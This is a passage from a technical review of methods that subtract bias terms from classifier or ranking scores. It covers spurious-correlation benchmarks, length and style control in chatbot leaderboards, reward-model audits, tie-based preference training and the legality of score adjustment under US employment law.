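| Worst-group accuracy | 28.1% | 77.8% |
| Gap for background | 32.1 | 4.8 |
| Gap for object | 28.0 | 3.3 |

These good results come from a setting that suits double subtraction, because the two attributes are independent given the label and the classes are equally common. *Inference Dynamics* reports 4,000 training images per class, and the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* confirms that the classes are balanced.

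Independence also makes the terms easier to estimate. A sixth of the training data contains about 33 images per class with a mismatched background, but only one or two where the background and the object are both mismatched. Two separate patch models can learn from the 33 images, while a single bias term for each combination of attributes would depend on the one or two.

Removing only one of the terms could have lowered accuracy for some groups. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear model with several independent shortcuts, after training on edited images has removed some of them. The remaining shortcuts and the target evidence add up in log-odds, so a helpful shortcut can cancel a misleading one. Suppose the car itself adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, the object adds 2.9 and the background subtracts 2.9. The total is 2, so the classifier is right. If we remove the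 object's contribution, the total drops to −0.9 and the classifier is wrong. Removing the background's contribution as well brings the total back to 2.

Alavi proves that accuracy in the worst group never falls as training removes more shortcuts, though accuracy in other groups can fall. Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the predicted pattern. The same arithmetic applies to subtraction if the log-odds are additive. Zhang and colleagues report results only for both terms together, so their experiment doesn't show how much harm a single subtraction would have done.

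The worst-group figure of 77.8% is also fairly imprecise. UrbanCars has 500 test images, or about 62 in each of its eight groups if they are equal in size. With that few images, the standard error from sampling alone is about five percentage points.

### Small and mismatched calibration sets

An outsider correcting someone else's model may have few labelled examples. For the big-nose attribute, Zhang and colleagues reduced the calibration set from a fifth of the size of the classifier's training set to a thousandth, or about 160 images. This widened the gap by 7.2 points and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. The gap with the larger set was 3.7 points, so it must have been about 11 with 160 images, which is still less than half the original 23.

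Small sets would be riskier for rarer groups. A random sample of 160 images from CelebA would contain only one or two blond men, and the estimate of the bias term for men would depend heavily on those one or two images.

In another test, the patch model learned from Labeled Faces in the Wild and then corrected a classifier on CelebA. The table compares this with the patch model trained on CelebA images.

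| Task | Worst-group accuracy, own images | Worst-group accuracy, other collection | Gap, own images | Gap, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose | 71.5% | 70.4% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Blond | 85.6% | 84.4% | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Attractive | 75.7% | 74.7% | 2.3 | 4.6 |

The results are almost as good as in the main experiment, which suggests that the patch model learned something about gender that carries over between collections. This is useful for anyone without access to the original data. The classifier was still tested on images from the collection it was trained on, so the test doesn't cover a change in the classifier's inputs. (For big noses, the paper's text repeats the gap and average accuracy from the main experiment, but its table gives the values for this test.)

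### Adding the term during training

Liu and colleagues tested the training form of the correction with inferred rather than labelled attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA, and group-balanced accuracy for Colored MNIST. The percentages in the last two headings are ratios of examples that break the correlation to examples that follow it.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Colored MNIST, 5% |
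|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9% | 46.9% | 35.2% | 82.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.8% | 81.5% | 53.0% | 84.0% |
| Feature augmentation | 87.7% | 84.1% | 65.2% | 89.7% |
| Logit correction | 90.5% | 88.1% | 71.3% | 91.2% |
| Group DRO, with attribute labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 63.1% | 84.2% |

Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and feature augmentation swaps features between examples to create more of the rare combinations. Group DRO is the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues. Logit correction came within a point of it on the two photograph sets without using group labels, and outperformed it on the digits.

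Part of the improvement comes from a second technique. Liu and colleagues blend images from rare groups with images from common groups that have the same label, which gives the network more varied examples. They tested the techniques separately and together on face photographs, with age as the label and gender as the attribute. Accuracy on the rare groups was 56.9% with neither technique, 63.2% with blending, 66.5% with the logarithmic term and 69.7% with both. The term alone produced about three quarters of the combined gain.

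Another experiment used the true groups, so errors in the inferred attribute could not affect the results. Test accuracy was 39.5% with ordinary training, 42.1% when each example was weighted by the inverse of its group's frequency, and 54.3% with the logarithmic term. In theory, weighting and the logarithmic term lead to the same ideal classifier, so the difference between them must come from how a real network learns.

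These tables, like those of Zhang and colleagues, leave out accuracy in the original proportions.

### More recent alternatives

Zhu and colleagues tested Project-Probe-Aggregate on CLIP features and reported how much the correction lowers average accuracy, a figure missing from the two earlier papers. Average accuracy here means accuracy on test data without weighting the groups equally.

| Data and CLIP network | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
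|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 7.9% → 84.3% | 93.5% → 88.3% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 65.9% → 87.2% | 97.6% → 94.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 11.9% → 91.1% | 94.7% → 92.1% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 28.3% → 90.4% | 94.7% → 91.0% |

The loss of 2.6 to 5.2 points is expected from the theory. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the attribute is an indoor or outdoor setting, average accuracy didn't fall.

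Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the logarithmic term by a factor that they varied from 0 to 2. As the factor increased, average accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy was highest near 1, the value the derivation gives. The best values were 1.2 for Waterbirds, 1.0 for CelebA and 0.9 for MetaShift. When they removed the term and kept the rest of the method, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 dropped from 84.3% to 54.4% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 29.4% on CelebA, which is some of the clearest evidence that the term itself causes the improvement.

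Two other methods subtract something from a trained network's internal activations instead of its logits. In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) compute the average activations of a common group and a rare group with the same label, such as blond women and blond men. The difference between the two averages is a direction that, in this example, should represent gender. They remove the part of every activation that lies along that direction. This requires access to the network's internals but no training.

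In the blond task, the best version raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 64.8%, while average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.5% to 84.0%, and average accuracy also improved. The outcome depended on the choice of direction. On UTKFace, using one direction throughout the network raised worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to as much as 79.7%, but using a separate direction for each layer lowered it to 51% or less.

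The reported results for MNLI sentence pairs contain errors. The figures for the uncorrected language model are identical to those for CelebA, and one corrected model is listed with a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% and an average of 73.0%, which is impossible because an average can't be lower than its lowest component.

Vitry and colleagues address the case where nobody has identified the attribute. For each class, they break the network's activations into about ten components, or concepts. For each misclassified example, they compute a small change in the activations that would make the right answer more likely. A concept is probably a shortcut if this change often adds it when the network has missed the class and often removes it when the network has wrongly predicted the class. They then suppress that concept in new inputs.

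This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Suppressing the same number of concepts at random gave 43.7% and 45.4%, although the CelebA figure varied widely between runs. On Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the data used to find the concepts. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape shared the same components, so removing one also removed some of the other.

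### Which results can be compared

The blond task in CelebA is the only one that all five studies used. Even there, the studies started from different networks.

| Study | What it changes | Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs | 46.1% → 85.6% | 95–96% → 92–95% (calculated above) |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole network, in training | 46.9% → 88.1% | Not reported |
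| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Linear classifier, in training | 11.9% → 91.1% | 94.7% → 92.1% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Activations | 47.8% → 64.8% | 94.9% → 94.2% |
| Vitry and colleagues | Activations | 43.4% → 53.8% | 95.3% → 94.9% |

(Gupta and colleagues call their last measure average-group accuracy. With one of four groups at 47.8%, an equally weighted average couldn't exceed 87%, so the 94.9% must be ordinary accuracy.)

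The first three methods did far better than the two that change activations, by a margin too large to be chance. The first three are harder to rank against each other. CelebA's test data include only 180 blond men, as Vitry and colleagues point out, so a worst-group accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Zhu and colleagues also had the advantage of using features from CLIP, which was trained on an enormous number of images and captions.

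For other data sets, the task differs between studies even though the name is the same. Gupta and colleagues use age as the spurious attribute in UTKFace, whereas Zhang and colleagues use ethnicity. Versions of Colored MNIST differ in how often colour matches the digit and how the colour is applied. Comparing these scores across studies therefore means little, and the change in score within each study is a better guide.

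The studies also differ in how much information about the attribute they use. Zhang and colleagues need attribute labels for every calibration image, about 27,000 photographs in their main CelebA experiments. Gupta and colleagues need them to compute their direction. Zhu and colleagues train without them but select models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. Liu and colleagues also gave every method group labels for validation in their additional tests on coloured digits. Only Vitry and colleagues avoid attribute labels when they identify and suppress the shortcut, and their improvement on CelebA is the smallest.

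Nobody outside the original team seems to have published a replication of the Rule Eraser results. The logarithmic term has independent support from Liu and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues, who tested it with different networks and different ways of inferring the groups, but both teams add the term during training. The evidence that a patch model can recover the term from a finished classifier's outputs accurately enough to correct the classifier comes from a single paper.

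## Evidence from systems in use

Nobody seems to have published an audit of a hiring, credit or face-recognition system in use whose operator subtracts a bias term from its outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested only their own classifiers, so their results don't show how the correction would work on a company's applicants or customers. A company could be using such a correction without announcing it.

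The best-documented practical use is in ranking chatbots. People or language models compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, but they tend to favor the longer one. Several ranking sites therefore estimate how much length contributes to the log-odds of winning and subtract that contribution.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval tests language models on 805 fixed instructions. The model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the win rate was easy to manipulate. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be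 concise lowered it to 22.9%.

Their correction starts with a logistic regression. The log-odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction x are

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x.

The first term is the difference in general strength. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is the weight of length for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. In the third, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ's measure how difficulty affects each model. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to a probability for each instruction, and average the probabilities. This average estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

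A bias-only model would predict the winner from length alone, so it would attribute to length any real strength of models that write long answers. The regression fits length and strength together, so the length coefficient φ_m depends on whether a model does better on the instructions where its answers are relatively long. The data can't separate the two effects for a model whose answers are always much longer than the baseline's, because the tanh is then close to 1 for every instruction. Since the regression penalises large values of φ_m, it should attribute most of the combined effect to strength and correct too little for length.

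The penalty is meant to prevent a form of cheating. Someone could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lose, and the regression attributes these losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

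For ordinary models, the correction made the ranking much harder to manipulate. The baseline's win rate now varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three prompt styles. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Some openly available models with long answers fell eight places.

The correction also raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the p-value for this difference was 0.07. The human voters preferred long answers too, and nobody had yet corrected their ranking for this. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge overvalued length compared with people, but it doesn't show that the corrected win rate measures quality independently of length.

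### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that A beats B are the difference between their strengths, β_A − β_B. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, added a term for style:

β_A − β_B + Σ_j γ_j z_j.

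Each z_j is the difference between the two answers in one of four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), number of headers, number of bold passages and number of lists. LMSYS divide each difference by the sum of the two values and then normalise it. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β's, which is equivalent to setting every style difference to zero.

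| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

With a coefficient of 0.249, one unit of normalised length difference raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. The coefficient for lists drops by almost three quarters when the regression also includes length, presumably because long answers contain more lists. Fitting the terms together avoids counting this overlap twice.

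The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone would have put Grok-2-mini 15th, and so would controlling for formatting alone. (LMSYS also write that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but their table has it in sixth place overall both before and after. It did rise from fourth to third on hard prompts.)

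The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Style control has been its default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same correction to its own votes. The choice of view can change a new model's rank considerably. Meta entered an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick in 2025, and The Decoder reported that it dropped from second place to fifth with style control on.

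Others have added more terms. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the regression to emojis and emotional tone, and called this sentiment control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also controls for loading time. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced terms for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Position is an ideal attribute to remove if the site assigns sides at random, because the better answer is then equally likely to be on either side.

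Style effects learned in one setting may not hold in another. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models could search the web, and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry ranking as the default for search. Historical data that Arena released in 2026 include rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. The code is also public, in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can check how much a model's rank depends on the correction.

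### Label preferences in language models

A language model can be used as a classifier by giving it an instruction and an input, then comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels as the next word. These probabilities depend partly on the prompt. For instance, the model may favour the label of the last example in the prompt.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measures this preference by replacing the input with a meaningless string such as "N/A". If the model gives "positive" a probability of 70% for "N/A" and 60% for a real film review, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41. Subtracting the first from the second leaves −0.44, so the corrected label is "negative", with a probability of 61%. The method raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

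Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, since a model may favour option A whatever it contains. One solution is to rotate the answers so that each appears once in every position, and average the log-probabilities for each answer. A fixed position preference adds the same amount to every answer's average, so it cancels. With four options, this requires four runs per question. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of runs by estimating the position preference on a few rotated questions and removing it from the model's answers to the rest.

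Subtracting a single stored preference works only if the preference is about the same for every input. Recent results on whether this holds are mixed. In 2026 tests by Matton and colleagues, for example, a term measured on a content-free input worked well for occupations but much less well for maths solutions.

### When longer answers are better

Removing the effect of length is justified only if length doesn't itself make an answer better. Suppose one extra unit of length raises the log-odds of winning by 0.25. The votes would look the same whether voters were impressed by the length or found the additional information useful. Subtracting 0.25 removes a bias in the first case but penalises an answer for being informative in the second. The β's don't help tell the two cases apart, because they describe each model's average strength and not the differences among its answers.

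LMSYS acknowledge that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and more often correct, and that a regression on votes can't separate the effect of length from that of correctness. They proposed randomised trials. Chen, Chiang and Li similarly warn that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

Evidence from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Chatbot Arena, suggests that style control can also remove some of the effect of quality on rankings. The site applies style control by default. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) compared its rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Controlling for formatting lowered the rank correlation with all seven tests. Controlling for all the style features together lowered it for six, and the seventh test had only ten models in common with the ranking. These are point estimates, so their consistent direction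 is more informative than any single difference. They don't contradict the AlpacaEval result, which came from a comparison with human votes rather than tests of ability.

*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) separates style from quality by experiment. The method uses regression to predict a score from surface features such as length and formatting, then subtracts the prediction. The first test used a reward model, a network trained to score answers as people would. For each of 353 programming problems, Weon and Kang took a correct solution and a version with one bug, and made a copy of each with added comments. The comments don't affect how the code runs, so any effect they have on the score is a bias with respect to correctness.

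| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of comments on correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Effect of comments on buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy, without comments | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Correct minus buggy, with comments | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Plain correct code beats commented buggy code | 50.7% | 58.6% |

Subtracting the bias term made the effect of comments indistinguishable from zero and left the effect of correctness almost unchanged. This was possible because correct and buggy code had comments equally often, so the surface features contained almost no information about correctness.

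Correcting for length alone increased the effect of added documentation on correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. The reward model gave higher scores to code with a full description but lower scores to code with a single bare comment, so no single adjustment for length could fix both. Even the broader correction did not transfer reliably to three other styles of comment. It overcorrected the bias in one, reduced it in another and increased it in the third.

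Weon and Kang then used data in which style and quality are hard to separate. The task was to find the sentence that answers a question, and the surface features included the number of words a sentence shares with the question. The table gives the AUROC for all sentences and for those where a prediction from surface features alone is wrong.

| Data | Surface prediction wrong | All sentences |
|---|---|---|
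| SQuAD | 0.706 → 0.882 | 0.932 → 0.836 |
| DuoRC | 0.807 → 0.863 | 0.951 → 0.867 |
| Natural Questions | 0.402 → 0.658 | 0.783 → 0.717 |

Scores improved where the surface features were misleading but got worse overall. Any correction should be expected to lower the overall score somewhat on data with the original proportions. But the improvement in the middle column is weak evidence of bias, because subtracting the surface prediction tends to help on examples where that prediction is wrong. In a simulation where the original score did not use the surface feature, subtraction still raised the AUROC on such examples from 0.903 to 0.987, while lowering the overall AUROC from 0.973 to 0.748. A sentence that shares words with a question is more likely to answer it, so removing the contribution of word overlap discards evidence.

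A further experiment shows how an unbiased judge can appear biased. Weon and Kang tested three recent language models whose scores for code showed no overall dependence on comments. They selected the code samples so that comments increasingly coincided with correctness. Comments then predicted the models' scores because correctness did. In one case, the share of variation in scores explained by surface features rose from zero to 71%. When comments and correctness matched perfectly, subtraction made the judges prefer correct code to buggy code less often, by 27 to 33 percentage points.

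Newer judges may also need less correction. On one set of questions, surface features explained 3% of the variation in scores from Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 31% for an older ranking network. Weon and Kang tested only four combinations of recent judge and task, too few to know how general this is. They recommend using the adjusted score alongside the original score to diagnose problems.

### Separating style from quality with ties

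The same confusion arises when developers train language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the answer that people preferred relative to the one they rejected. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can come to rely on a spurious feature such as length. Preferred answers may be longer on average, or length may correlate with features people care about and so share some of their predictive value. Both are properties of the data distribution, so collecting more comparisons from it doesn't help.

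Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so the model gains nothing by favouring either. Let m be the model's margin on a tie, meaning the difference in the reward that it implicitly assigns to the two answers. In a log-linear model, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

tanh(|m|/2).

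A tie with a margin of 2 gives a signal of 0.76, one with a margin of 0.2 gives about 0.10, and one with a margin of zero gives none. (The signal also depends on how far apart the answers are in the spurious features.) Moya and colleagues therefore choose the ties with the largest margins, or select them by calculating each tie's effect, which takes more compute. In simple models and language models, selecting ties this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

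Ties are also relevant to subtraction because the two answers have the same target features. The margin between them therefore comes entirely from spurious features, which is what a bias term should capture. Like Weon and Kang's added comments, ties provide information that ordinary votes lack. They can be difficult to make, however, because an answer can easily be shortened without losing anything useful only if the extra text is padding, and otherwise it can't be done.

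### Adjusting employment scores by race or sex

Correcting test scores for bias could violate job applicants' legal rights. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group, so two applicants with the same answers could receive different scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice, known as race norming. Employers selecting people for jobs or promotions may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

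The wording closely matches the correction. When the attribute is visible, subtraction amounts to using separate cutoffs, so an employer that corrected for sex would apply different cutoffs to men and women. Estimating an applicant's sex with a patch model instead of reading it from a form probably makes no difference, because the adjustment still depends on sex.

An employer could argue that a CV classifier is not a test, since the provision doesn't define "test". The employer could also argue that the correction does the opposite of race norming, since under conditional independence it gives a man and a woman with the same target evidence the same score. This second argument seems weaker because the provision prohibits the adjustment itself and makes no exception for one that offsets a bias in the original score.

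Legal scholars have mostly discussed a related case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, reasoning in part that the ban on rescoring a test by race also keeps an employer from discarding the results for racial reasons. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) concludes that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards would invite the same objection, and that it is safer to build fairness into the design. Pauline Kim replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the ruling leaves employers free to audit an algorithm and change it for future applicants.

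Neither position settles whether subtraction is legal. The employer chooses the rule in advance, as Kroll and colleagues advise, but the rule changes each applicant's score according to race or sex. No court seems to have decided whether the 1991 ban covers such a rule. Adding the bias term during training may be easier to defend, because the finished classifier applies one cutoff to everyone and needs no separate estimate of the attribute. In theory, the two procedures can produce identical scores, so their legality may depend on when the employer uses the attribute rather than on who gets the job.
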